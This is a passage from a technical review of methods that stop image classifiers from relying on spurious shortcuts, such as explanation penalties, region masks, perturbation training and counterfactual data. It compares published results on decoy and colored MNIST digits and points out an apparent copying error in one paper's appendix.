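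Developers usually can't impose smoothness on the shortcut alone. In a neural network, smoothness comes from penalizing large parameters, which also flattens the response to the core feature. Heo and colleagues derive a similar dependence on parameter size for networks with one hidden layer. They also trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional data with a gradient penalty on the vertical axis. Without a parameter penalty, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at each training point but curved in between, and a strong parameter penalty straightened it.

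More masked examples of the same kind would not solve this problem. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a model that meets the constraints on enough sampled inputs will also approximately meet them on new inputs from the same distribution, provided the set of possible models is not too complex. If no training image shows a 3 with the patch shade of an 8, the guarantee doesn't cover such images.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize the largest gradient anywhere near each example instead of the gradient at the example itself. With *m* for the mask, ⊙ for multiplication position by position and ξ for a shift of size at most ε, their penalty is

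$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\varepsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m\odot\xi) \big\|$$

The cubic rule has a slope of 1.125 at *s* = 0.5, so a radius of 0.5 is enough to detect it. If the masked gradient is at most δ* throughout the neighborhood, moving the shortcut a distance ε changes the output by at most δ*ε. (Ghitu and colleagues give a slightly looser bound.) The output can still change outside the neighborhood, so a small radius misses a rule that switches abruptly halfway between *s* = −1 and *s* = 1. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient-based search or by a calculation that guarantees an upper bound.

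### Training on perturbed inputs

Heo and colleagues constrain predictions instead of gradients. They perturb the masked positions and require the model to keep predicting the original label:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ \ell\big(f(x_n;\theta), y_n\big) + \gamma \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n;\theta), y_n\big) \Big\}$$

Here γ sets the weight of the second term, and κ is the furthest that any single masked position can move.

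The size of κ determines what this objective can rule out. In the two-input example, training with κ covers shortcut values from 1 − κ to 1 + κ for the positive class and from −1 − κ to −1 + κ for the negative class. Below κ = 1 these ranges don't overlap, so a rule that switches at *s* = 0 fits both classes without using *c*. Above κ = 1 they overlap, and no rule based on *s* alone can fit both. At κ = 2 the objective includes the counterfactual example from before, the input *c* = 1, *s* = −1 with label 1.

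With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the gray patches on consecutive digits differ by about 0.1, but those on 0 and 9 differ by 0.88. A κ of 0.1 would make the patches on consecutive digits hard to tell apart, but a network could still tell a 0 from a 9 by the patch.

Theorem 2 describes what such training achieves. It introduces coverage, *C*, the greatest distance along the shortcut axis from any possible input to the nearest input on which training has brought the loss close to zero. Despite its name, a lower value is better, and *C* is zero if training succeeds everywhere. In the same Gaussian process setting,

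$$|f(x + [0,\delta]) - f(x)| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

where δ<sub>max</sub> and *f*<sub>max</sub> are the largest shortcut change and function value in the input domain. Smoothness still appears in the bound, but training can now reduce *C* instead, which leaves the model free to vary sharply with the core feature.

The worst perturbation is hard to find, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations: averaging the loss over random noise, searching for a harmful perturbation by gradient steps, and interval bound propagation. The last passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a guaranteed bound on the loss, but it scales poorly to large networks.

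Averaging over noise fails when many masked pixels reveal the label, as their Proposition 1 shows for the regression problem described earlier, here with *D* irrelevant inputs that match *y* exactly and noise of variance 1/*K* in the relevant one. After training on copies with independent noise of variance 1 in each irrelevant input, the weights are

$$w_{\text{each irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{D+K}, \qquad w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{D+K}$$

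The *D* irrelevant inputs together get a weight of *D*/(*D* + *K*). With *K* = 10, that is 9% for a single irrelevant input, 62% for the sixteen pixels of a patch and 99% for 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST image. When the model averages the pixels, their noise cancels out, so a large masked region still reveals the label.

Noise that shifts all the masked pixels together cannot cancel out. In the same linear model, shared noise of variance 1 leaves the irrelevant inputs with a total weight of 1/(1 + *K*), or 9%, however many there are. The worst-case perturbation can also move every pixel in the same direction, so the objective itself does not have this weakness. Heo and colleagues attribute the problem to the approximations, which get worse as the masked region grows.

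The gradient penalty also depends on *D* in this model. The irrelevant inputs get a total weight of *D*/(*D* + λ*K*), which is the same formula with λ in place of the noise variance. But the developer can make λ as large as they like, whereas noise soon exceeds the range of possible pixel values. A λ of 1,000 lowers the total for 784 pixels from 99% to 7%. This may partly explain why Heo and colleagues got their best results on decoy digits by combining a gradient penalty with perturbations.

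The exact match between noise and penalty holds only for linear models. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, derive what small noise does in a nonlinear one. Applied to masked inputs with noise variance σ², their expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \approx \ell + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{mask}}\Big( \partial_j f^{\top} H\, \partial_j f + \sum_k g_k\,\partial_j^2 f_k \Big)$$

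where *g* and *H* are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the model's outputs. The first part in the brackets is a gradient penalty, and the second depends on how the function curves. With cross-entropy, both *g* and *H* approach zero on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently, so small noise has little effect there. Pal and colleagues add a term that penalizes any difference between the outputs with and without noise, which keeps the gradient penalty active on those examples as well.

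### Turning a mask into counterfactual examples

A mask can produce counterfactual examples if the perturbations to the masked region are large enough. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018), a user marks the parts of an input that a model wrongly relied on, and a program adds copies of the input to the training data with the same label but new content in the marked parts. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) classifies this method as changing the dataset rather than adding a penalty to the loss. The method works with any type of model because it needs no gradients.

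Teso and Kersting allow three sources for the new content: random values, a chosen alternative value, or the same part of another example in the same class. The same-class option does not help with perfectly confounded data. Every 3 has a patch of shade 180, so replacing one 3's patch with another's does not change the shade.

Random values work better, but how the program draws them matters. If each of the sixteen pixels gets its own random value between 0 and 255, the values largely cancel, as in Proposition 1, and their average stays close to 128, with a standard deviation of about 18. The copies then contain speckled patches of medium brightness that never resemble the uniform white patch of a 0 or the uniform dark patch of a 9. A network could learn to ignore speckled patches while still relying on uniform ones.

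Picking one of the ten training shades at random for the whole patch avoids the problem. Nine in ten copies then fall into one of the 90 empty groups. With one copy per original image, the shade matches the label in 55% of the combined data, because it matches in all the originals and a tenth of the copies. Training on the copies alone, or reweighting the groups, lowers this to 10%, the rate expected by chance.

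In photographs, the masked region may be the entire background. *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) fills it with random values, shuffled pixels or a background from an image of another class, and keeps the label. The paper calls these images "factual" and uses "counterfactual" for images with the foreground removed. Backgrounds from other classes fill empty groups, but if two classes are perfectly confounded, training on those copies alone would reverse the confounding, because every waterbird would have a land background and every landbird a water background.

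### What a mask presupposes

A mask can remove a shortcut only if the shortcut occupies different positions from the features the model should learn. A patch in the corner does, but a digit's color occupies the same pixels as its shape.

It also assumes there is no second shortcut outside the marked region. If the linear example had a third input *t*, also equal to *y*, penalizing the weight on *s* would leave the condition *w*<sub>c</sub> + *w*<sub>t</sub> = 1, and the smallest-norm solution would divide the weight equally between the core feature and the new shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues saw something similar in photographs of skin lesions. After they penalized reliance on colored patches next to the lesions, heatmaps of the network's explanations highlighted dark image corners, a possible shortcut that nobody had marked.

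Incomplete masks hurt some methods more than others. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only the top half of each decoy patch, most loss-based methods did nearly as well as with full masks, but adding altered copies lost much of its benefit. The bottom half of the patch was still visible in every copy and still matched the label.

### What a counterfactual example presupposes

Counterfactual examples can be made even when the shortcut occupies the same pixels as the true feature, but making them requires a way to change the shortcut without changing anything else. Image-editing software can easily recolor a digit, but a generator trained on the confounded data faces the same ambiguity as the classifier, because color and shape never vary separately in that data. *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) lists identifying the underlying factors from confounded data as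 a necessary step.

The examples must also cover enough values of the shortcut. Even with two binary features, a nonlinear model needs more than one counterfactual example. The rule "predict 1 if either *c* or *s* is 1" fits the original data and the example *c* = 1, *s* = −1, *y* = 1, but it is wrong at *c* = −1, *s* = 1, the group that remains empty. With ten shades there are 90 such groups. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) draws a value for each factor independently and uniformly, so every combination can occur.

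Changing the shortcut and keeping the label has the same limitation as a mask, because a second, unedited shortcut still matches the label. Changing the core feature and flipping the label avoids this. In the example with *s* and *t*, the edited point *c* = −1, *s* = 1, *t* = 1, *y* = −1 forces *w*<sub>c</sub> to be 1, and the smallest-norm solution gives both shortcuts zero weight without the editor having to identify either one.

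But the editor then has to change every core feature. Joshi and He show that a model can't distinguish unedited core features from spurious ones, because both stay the same while the label flips. If annotators reverse sentences only by inserting "not", for example, a model can learn to rely only on negation. In their linear model, with all variances and both mean vectors' lengths set to 1, incomplete edits do worse than no edits if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the core features' squared mean.

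Finally, someone has to know the right label for the changed example. If only a gray patch changes, the old label still applies because the patch has nothing to do with the digit. Ross and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model for pneumonia patients learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of readmission. Asthma raises the medical risk, but the asthma patients in the data had received better care. An editor who deleted asthma from a patient's record could not assume that the recorded outcome still applied, and a mask over asthma would hide relevant information. The correct label would have to come from someone who knows how such a patient would fare with the same care.

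## Experiments with decoy digits

Digits with an irrelevant patch are convenient for testing both masks and counterfactual examples. The program that adds the patch can record which pixels it covers, so exact masks require no manual labeling. It can also create counterfactual examples by changing the patch's shade without altering the digit. Ordinary training has reached between 15% and 79% test accuracy on such digits, partly because researchers built the decoys differently.

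### A small patch in a corner

The original dataset is Decoy MNIST, in which Ross and colleagues added a gray corner patch to each digit image. The patch's shade reveals the label in training but is random in the test set. Their network, with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, scored only 55% on the test set after ordinary training. It mistook a 7 for a 3 in one test image, and heatmaps of the pixels that mattered highlighted the patch.

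Ross and colleagues then marked the patch as irrelevant in every training image and added their gradient penalty. Test accuracy rose to 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary digits. The images and labels had not changed, so the masks and the gradient penalty account for the whole gain of about 41 percentage points.

A network trained without masks still scores 55%, far above the 10% that a network using only the patch would score. Ross and colleagues' explanation is that the decoy rule is not especially simple and the digits' shapes are not especially complex. The patch covers 16 of 784 pixels, can appear in any of four corners, and helps only a network that can distinguish ten evenly spaced shades.

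They found the same pattern in tabular data after joining measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumors, so that either set of columns could predict the label. A network scored 92% on average over 350 random splits, but only 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test set. After training with masks over those columns, it scored almost the same with and without them.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, repeated the digit experiment with a convolutional network, the standard type for images. Over thirty runs, ordinary training averaged 60.1% on the test. They compared three explanation penalties, which differ in how they measure the importance of the marked pixels:

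- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues reached 99.0%.
- Expected gradients, which averages gradients over blends of the image with other images, reached 97.8%.
- Contextual decomposition, which reached 97.2%, splits the network's output layer by layer into the contribution of the marked pixels and everything else. Rieger and colleagues introduced this penalty, called CDEP.

Rieger and colleagues treat the three results as roughly equal. They call the task relatively simple because the patch is always in a corner and does not overlap the digit. CDEP also used about as much computation time and memory on this task as the other penalties. CDEP becomes more efficient when a developer freezes a network's early layers and trains only the last ones.

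Friedrich and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with six methods and five runs of each. They also made a second dataset by adding the patches to Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class set of small clothing images. Ordinary training reached 78.9% accuracy on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing, compared with 98.8% and 89.1% for the same networks on images without patches. The gradient penalty closed both gaps, reaching 98.8% and 89.4%.

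The counterexample method, which adds copies of the training images with new content in the masked region, did about as well on digits (98.9%) and slightly worse on clothing (87.7%). This is direct evidence that the same mask can specify either where a penalty applies or which pixels a program replaces.

The results across the three studies are:

| Study | Test accuracy without patches in the data | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty |
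|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, digits | 96% | 55% | about 96% |
| Rieger and colleagues, digits | – | 60.1% | 99.0% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, digits | 98.8% | 78.9% | 98.8% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, clothing | 89.1% | 58.3% | 89.4% |

Results vary far more in the column for ordinary training than in the column for the gradient penalty. A network can fit the labels with any mixture of shade and shape, so the result depends on the architecture, the length of training and other details unrelated to the task. Two convolutional networks ended up almost 19 points apart on the digits. These details matter much less once a penalty rules out the patch.

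### Whether the masks did the work

An explanation penalty also constrains the network in general, and that alone might weaken a shortcut. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by training with arbitrary masks. If a method works because of what the masks mark, arbitrary masks should leave test accuracy near the 78.9% of ordinary training. The table gives results on digits for correct masks, masks that cover only half of each patch, and arbitrary masks. The last column gives results on clothing with correct masks.

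| Method | Correct masks | Half masks | Arbitrary masks | Clothing, correct masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 98.5% | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM heatmaps | 97.4% | 88.4% | 74.7% | 78.6% |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1% | 96.1% | 56.8% | 87.6% |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.7% | 76.7% |
| Reward for the right region (HINT) | 96.6% | 96.6% | 83.0% | 58.2% |
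| Altered copies | 98.9% | 85.6% | 79.2% | 87.7% |

The gradient penalty and the altered copies pass this test. Correct masks raised their accuracy by about 20 points, while arbitrary masks raised it by only 3.3 and 0.3 points, respectively. CDEP fails, because arbitrary masks helped it almost as much as correct ones. On clothing, arbitrary masks still gave CDEP 12.2 of the 18.4 points that correct masks did. Friedrich and colleagues question CDEP's reliability for this reason. The result also makes the 97.2% that Rieger and colleagues report for CDEP weaker evidence for the value of masks than the 99.0% they report for the gradient penalty.

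HINT rewards the network for giving importance to the right region instead of penalizing it for relying on the patch. It did not improve results on the clothing images with correct masks, but gained 21 points there with half masks. Correct masks should not give a worse result than half masks, so HINT's performance probably depends more on tuning than on the masks.

The altered copies lost most of their benefit with half masks. On clothing, they gained only 3.4 points, against 29.4 with full masks. The gradient penalty lost less there, gaining 24.2 points instead of 31.1. A network that has learned not to respond to the top half of a uniform patch apparently also makes less use of the bottom half, though the penalty doesn't require it.

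Accuracy on digits with random patches is a more reliable guide to success than heatmaps. Friedrich and colleagues measured how strongly three explanation methods highlighted the patch. For the network with the gradient penalty, the score based on gradients fell from 23.1% to 0.0%, but Grad-CAM, which uses a late convolutional layer, still gave 13.3%, and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions on altered copies of the image, gave 32.1%. This network classified digits with random patches as well as one that had never seen a patch. With HINT, accuracy rose by almost 18 points even though the Grad-CAM score also rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%. Each penalty mainly lowers the score it was built to lower, so a low score on that measure is weak evidence of how the network will perform on new images.

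### How many masks a network needs

Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masked examples to switch the network's rule on their toy color images, or 50 if every batch contained some. Friedrich and colleagues varied the number of masks on decoy digits and clothing. With tens of thousands of training images, a few dozen masks were enough for the gradient penalty to overcome the patch. Training on altered copies took considerably more examples. That makes sense, because a few dozen copies add only a few dozen counterexamples to a dataset in which every other image supports the shortcut, whereas the developer can make the penalty on a few dozen masks as strong as necessary.

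When a mask removes the shortcut, the network still has to learn the core feature from the labels. Ross and colleagues saw this on the toy color images when they varied the amount of training data. With every pixel masked except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. With only the corners masked, it did worse than without masks until it had enough data. They suggest the remaining rule is harder to learn because three top pixels can differ in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only four.

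Masks can also help when they are introduced late in training. Friedrich and colleagues trained networks normally for 50 epochs (passes through the data), until they relied heavily on the patch, and then switched on each correction method. Four of the six methods restored test accuracy, but CDEP and the penalty on influence functions did not. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, which they attributed to insufficient tuning. A developer who discovers a patch after training may therefore not need to start over.

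### A decoy that fills half the image

Three penalties score between 97% and 99% on the small-patch images, so these images no longer separate good methods from mediocre ones. Heo and colleagues found the same and built a harder version. A plain decoy fills one half of each image and the digit fills the other, with their sides chosen at random. The decoy's color reveals the label in every training image, but in the validation and test images it matches a different label chosen at random.

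The test also differs from Ross and colleagues'. With random shades, the patch matches the digit about one time in ten, so a network that uses only the patch scores about 10%. If the patch's shade always belongs to another digit, such a network scores zero.

Heo and colleagues report average accuracy over the ten digits and accuracy on the worst digit, over three runs. Their groups are the ten labels, whereas the first section of this reference defined worst-group accuracy over combinations of label and decoy color. The worst digit is still a demanding measure because every test image has a combination of label and color that never appears in training. But each digit's accuracy pools all of its colors, so it can hide a color that misleads the network.

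| Method | Outside information | Average | Worst digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Group DRO | None (the groups are the labels) | 64.1% | 28.1% |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | Masks | 14.5% | 10.0% |
| Random noise in the masked half | Masks | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| Gradient penalty | Masks | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Perturbations found by gradient search | Masks | 67.6% | 51.4% |
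| Perturbations with interval bounds | Masks | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| Gradient search and gradient penalty | Masks | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | Masks | 96.9% | 95.0% |

ERM does far worse when the decoy fills half the image than when it is a small patch. Heo and colleagues attribute the gap to the much larger volume of simple features. Half of a 28-by-28 image is 392 pixels, compared with 16 for the patch, and each of these pixels indicates the label. During training, the weights on all of them receive the same signal, so together they change the output much faster than the weights on a digit's strokes do. A large block is also easy to recognize on either side of the image, while the model has to find the small patch in one of four corners.

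CDEP fell from 97.2% in Rieger and colleagues' experiment to 14.5% here, slightly below ERM. This fits the result with arbitrary masks. If CDEP succeeded on small patches by constraining the network in general, a stronger shortcut could easily overcome that constraint. Random noise also does poorly, as Heo and colleagues' analysis of averaging predicts for a large masked region.

### Why two partial remedies work together

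The gradient penalty and the perturbations each reach only about 70% accuracy on their own, but combining them raises it to 96.9%. To find out why, Heo and colleagues measured the size of the gradient in the decoy half of the training images, and its ratio to the gradient in the digit half. The median size was 0.0023 for the gradient penalty and 6.7 for the interval bounds, but the gradient penalty had the higher median ratio, 0.26 compared with 0.05.

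The gradient penalty made the network almost insensitive to the decoy half of the input, but it also reduced sensitivity to the digit, so the decoy still had about a quarter of the digit's influence. With the interval bounds, the network stayed sensitive to the digit and the decoy had a twentieth of the digit's influence, but the response to the decoy was still large in absolute terms. Combining the two terms made the response to the decoy small, both in absolute terms and relative to the response to the digit.

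Timing may also contribute. Training with interval bounds works better when the permitted perturbation starts small and grows. Heo and colleagues point out that the network can learn the shortcut while the perturbation is still small, and that the shortcut is then hard to remove. A gradient penalty acts from the first step, so it can limit the network's reliance on the decoy until the perturbations are large enough.

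How large they have to be is visible in tests with different limits κ on the perturbation of each pixel. These used perturbations found by gradient search, alone and with a gradient penalty of strength λ = 1:

| Limit κ | Perturbations alone | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.5% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 19.1% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 67.6% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 97.5% |
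| 5 | 57.0% | 93.8% |

Small perturbations barely help, because they leave the colors of different digits distinguishable, as in the two-input example of the previous section. When the perturbation size increases from 0.1 to 1, accuracy rises by 43 points for perturbations alone and by 37 with the gradient penalty. Beyond 1, the exact size matters little for the combined method, whose accuracy stays above 93%. The combined method also works with a wide range of penalty strengths. With κ = 3, its accuracy was between 91.6% and 96.9% for values of λ from 0.1 to 5, but 75.5% with a negligible penalty of 0.0001.

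Adding perturbations helped with more than one penalty. It raised the score of CDEP from 14.5% to 84.8%, and that of a penalty on integrated gradients, another attribution method, from 26.7% to 80.5%. But combining a penalty with perturbations did not always beat perturbations alone. In a small vision transformer, an architecture built on attention, ERM scored 10.0%, a penalty on attention maps 19.0%, perturbations 64.6%, and the two together 63.1%.

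Ghitu and colleagues combine both ideas in a single penalty on the largest masked gradient near each example. In 2025 they tested its three versions on Decoy MNIST and on a new synthetic benchmark derived from a medical diagnosis problem.

### Group DRO's 64.1%

Group DRO scored 49 points above ERM and only about four points below the methods that used masks to perturb the decoy. This result is a problem for the argument that reweighting cannot help with perfectly confounded data. Each group consisted of one digit with its own decoy color, so no group contained a counterexample. Group DRO could only give some digits more weight than others, and the ten digits were already about equally common.

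An appendix table in Heo and colleagues' paper suggests a mundane explanation. The table lists results for different settings of three methods, and the first line for each method appears to be the setting used in the main comparison. That line matches the main result exactly for the perturbations alone and for perturbations with the gradient penalty. For the gradient penalty alone, it should therefore show 72.5% on average and 46.2% on the worst digit, but it shows 64.1% and 28.1%, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The main comparison lists the same accuracies and standard deviations for group DRO.

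Two different methods are very unlikely to agree on two averages and two standard deviations over three runs. Someone probably copied one result into the wrong place, and the paper does not explain the match. There are two ways this could have happened:

- The group DRO line may contain a result of the gradient penalty. In that case the paper gives no result for group DRO on these digits, and the 72.5% comes from a setting outside the table.
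- The table of settings may contain the group DRO result by mistake. In that case the 64.1% is real and still needs an explanation.

The order of the lines favors the first reading, since the other two methods match their own main results. The gradient penalty's results at other settings don't settle the question, because they range from 39.2% at λ = 5 to 50.1% at λ = 100, and either 64.1% or 72.5% would stand out at λ = 10. The same appendix contains another mix-up. It describes a convolutional network with two outputs under the heading for decoy digits and a fully connected network with ten under the heading for skin lesions, but ten outputs fit the digits and two fit the choice between cancerous and benign lesions.

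The accompanying code does not help much. The README of the repository, *robust mlx*, lists five methods, and group DRO is not among them.

If the 64.1% is real, it would have to come from something other than the group weights' ability to detect the shortcut, because the shortcut works equally well on every training image. One possibility is that Group DRO slows the learning of the decoy and lets the network learn more about shape, either because it keeps shifting weight between the digits or because its usual settings include strong regularization. Another is model selection, since the validation images had mismatched decoys and could have been used to pick settings that happened to produce a network that used shape. Selection alone would not be enough, though, because it only helps if some runs learn shape, and ERM scored only 15.1% with the same kind of validation images.

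Even at face value, the result is poor for group DRO, a method meant to protect the worst group. Accuracy on the worst digit is only 28.1%, compared with at least 95% for the combined methods. The result shows at most that a training procedure can happen to learn the core feature, not that labels in perfectly confounded data identify which feature is core. A rerun with settings chosen on matching decoys would show how much of the gain remains.

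### Counterexamples that enter through validation

The decoys in Heo and colleagues' validation images don't match the digits, so tuning a method's settings on these images gives it the kind of outside help described in the first section. If the decoys matched, a network that relied only on color would score higher than one that read the digits but sometimes got them wrong.

Training scores from the studies indicate the size of that bias. Ross and colleagues' network scored 99.6% in training with patches and 98% without them. On Friedrich and colleagues' clothing images, training accuracy was 99.5% without the gradient penalty and 98.7% with it, although the penalty raised test accuracy by 31 points. The networks would probably rank in the same order on a validation set with matching patches, so choosing by validation accuracy would select the wrong one.

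Ross and colleagues avoid the problem by balancing the penalty term against the cross-entropy, a rule that does not involve accuracy. They reason that a much smaller penalty lets the network fit the labels using the patch, while a much larger one makes the labels irrelevant, so the network can only guess. In their test, missing the balance by a factor of ten made little difference.

A developer can apply this rule without counterexamples, but the evidence for it relies on them. Ross and colleagues justify the rule by showing that test accuracy is highest when the terms are balanced, and their test data did not share the confound. The rule also has to be reapplied for new data or a new network, because the value of λ does not transfer. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, but with Heo and colleagues' data and network, a gradient penalty of 1,000 gave 49.6% accuracy, well below that group's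 best result.

The other studies differ in how they choose the penalty strength. In describing the gradient penalty, Friedrich and colleagues repeat the advice to keep the two loss terms at the same order of magnitude. Rieger and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that did best on a validation set. Whether that choice used outside help depends on the patches in that set. If their shades were random, nine in ten validation images would be counterexamples. If their shades matched the digits as in training, a network would gain no validation accuracy by ignoring the patch, and the high test scores would be more impressive.

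In Heo and colleagues' experiments, the choice of settings matters much more for some methods than for others. The gradient penalty alone ranged from 39.2% to 64.1% over the listed settings and reached 72.5% in the main comparison, so a developer without counterexamples could easily have ended up 20 or 30 points lower. The combined method's result hardly depends on the settings, provided κ is at least 1 and λ at least 0.1, so its 96.9% is much better evidence for masks than the 72.5% is. The validation images could still have helped if Heo and colleagues also used them to decide when to stop training.

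Choosing settings on a validation set with mismatched decoys gives ERM and group DRO new information about the task, because they have no masks. It adds nothing for methods that use masks. Someone with a mask already knows that the decoy does not affect the label, and can build such a set by repainting the marked half of any training image in the color of another digit and keeping the label. A fair comparison would therefore choose the settings for ERM and group DRO on matching decoys.

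The repainted images are much more useful if the developer also trains on them instead of using them only for validation. In training, they would fill the empty groups, so group DRO, with groups defined by both digit and decoy color, would have counterexamples to upweight. Friedrich and colleagues reached 98.9% with altered copies through ordinary training on the enlarged dataset, without group weights.

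## Experiments with colored digits

A mask can cover a decoy patch without covering the digit, but a digit's color occupies the same pixels as its shape, so any mask that removes the color also removes the shape.

Heatmaps have the same problem. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a convolutional network on digits whose color matched the label. It classified every training image correctly, but only 23% of the test images, which had shuffled or inverted colors. For example, it labeled a 0 as a 9 when the 0 had the color of the training 9s. The heatmap for this error highlights the strokes of the 0, which are the pixels a person would want the network to use, so a reviewer has no region to mark as irrelevant.

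Masking individual color channels doesn't help either. Let *m*<sub>i</sub>, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the stroke at pixel *i*, and let (*r*, *g*, *b*) be the digit's color. The three input values at that pixel are then

$$x_i = (m_i r,\; m_i g,\; m_i b)$$

Changing a digit's shape alters the *m*<sub>i</sub> and changing its color alters *r*, *g* and *b*, but both changes affect the same 3 × 784 = 2,352 input values. A mask can only mark some of these values as irrelevant, whereas making a network ignore color would require ruling out certain joint changes across all of them.

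### One color per digit, inverted in the test

Rieger and colleagues tested three explanation penalties on perfectly confounded colored digits. In their ColorMNIST, each of the ten digits has its own color in training, and the test set inverts the colors. The scores are averages over thirty runs:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients | 10.0% |
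| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | 31.0% |

On digits with a small gray patch, the same three penalties had all scored at least 97%.

Random guessing scores 10%, so a network that scores 0.2% must have learned something. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) describes the inversion as replacing each color value with one minus that value, which turns red into cyan. In Stammer and colleagues' example, a digit instead takes the training color of another digit. Either way, the test color is far from the digit's training color, so a network that relies on color is almost always wrong.

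Gupta and colleagues' ordinary network scored 0.0% with inverted colors and 16.6% with random colors, where using color alone would give about 10%. It had probably learned a little about shape, but not enough to outweigh a color that consistently matched the wrong digit.

The 10.0% for expected gradients is higher than 0.2%, but Rieger and colleagues report that the method reached this level only when the penalty had reduced the network to a constant prediction. Such a network ignores its input, so no pixel has any importance and the explanation penalty is zero. If the penalty is strong enough, the total loss is lower for this network than for one that uses the pixels to predict the labels. Labeling every image a 4, for example, is right for about one digit in ten whatever the colors are, so the network reaches 10% without relying on color or learning any shape.

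Constant predictions are easy to miss in a table of results. Gupta and colleagues also trained networks on digits filled with a different texture for each class. Their ordinary network scored 11.35% on each of four test sets with different colors and textures. MNIST's 10,000 test images include 1,135 ones, so the network was almost certainly labeling every image a 1.

On the advice of the developers of expected gradients, Rieger and colleagues also tried a version of the method that penalizes differences in importance between the red, green and blue channels. It didn't get above 10% either. One reason may be that expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and a reference image. A network that reads only brightness has equal gradients in all three channels, but on a pure red digit the differences from the reference image are unequal. The penalty would therefore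 count against a network that already ignores color.

### How a penalty on single pixels reached 31%

The penalty that reached 31% relies on the fact that a single pixel can reveal a digit's color but not its shape. Rieger and colleagues penalized the contribution of each pixel on its own, which leaves the network free to use combinations of pixels. Penalizing every pixel in every image would have taken a lot of computation, so they applied the penalty to a sample of pixels in each training batch, choosing positions where digits tend to have strokes.

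Two simplified units in a network illustrate why contextual decomposition suits this purpose better than gradients. Both receive two pixel values, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, which are 1 where there is a stroke and 0 elsewhere:

$$u_{\text{color}} = x_1 + x_2 \qquad\qquad u_{\text{shape}} = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The first unit adds up the amount of a color, and the second responds only when both pixels belong to a stroke. When both pixels are 1, each unit has a gradient of 1 with respect to *x*<sub>1</sub>, so a gradient penalty penalizes both equally. But when only *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1, it contributes 1 to the first unit and nothing to the second. Contextual decomposition estimates how much a pixel contributes on its own, so its penalty falls mainly on the color unit.

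Unlike a region mask, this rule describes the kind of feature the network should avoid rather than where it occurs. The same rule applies to every image, and nobody has to mark any part of a digit.

The rule describes color only roughly, though. If the shape unit receives only the red channel, it detects two red pixels side by side, which every red digit contains. Neither pixel contributes anything alone, so the penalty does not apply, even though the unit still detects red well. This may be why accuracy stops at 31%. Stammer and colleagues describe the gain as slight and the penalty as specific to this task.

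Accuracy rose as Rieger and colleagues strengthened the penalty, which is evidence that the penalty produced the gain. The rise is weaker evidence that the choice of single pixels mattered, because CDEP had also helped on decoy digits when the masks were arbitrary. A run with a penalty on arbitrary groups of pixels would help separate the two explanations.

Gupta and colleagues' test of a CDEP network also suggests that the network still uses color. It scored 23.4% with inverted colors and 37.4% with random ones. A network that ignored color should have scored about the same on both.

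### What recoloring and grayscale conversion supply

Rieger and colleagues point out that reducing the images to one color channel would easily solve the task. They kept the colors to measure how far a penalty can change what a network relies on.

The first is to repaint each training digit in one of the ten colors at random and keep its label. This fills the empty groups, as random shades do for decoy patches. Unlike the single-pixel rule, repainting specifies exactly which change should not affect the label.

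The second is to remove the color. A standard conversion to grayscale gives red a weight of 0.299, green 0.587 and blue 0.114, so a pure yellow digit has a brightness of 0.89 and a pure blue one 0.11. The shade of the strokes can therefore still reveal the label, much as the shade of the decoy patch did. Rescaling each image so that its brightest pixel is white removes this clue.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) compares invariant risk minimization (IRM) with a grayscale baseline on a two-class dataset with two colors per label. It divides the training data either into four environments, each with a fixed color per label, or into two environments that mix each label's colors 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, while the grayscale baseline "worked perfectly". If the two labels shared no colors, IRM's result would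 be expected, because color would determine the label in every environment.

Colored digits are a useful stand-in for images in which no simple program can separate the shortcut from the core feature. Researchers working with such images therefore try to learn the separation from the data, which requires another source of information.

### Counterfactual generative networks

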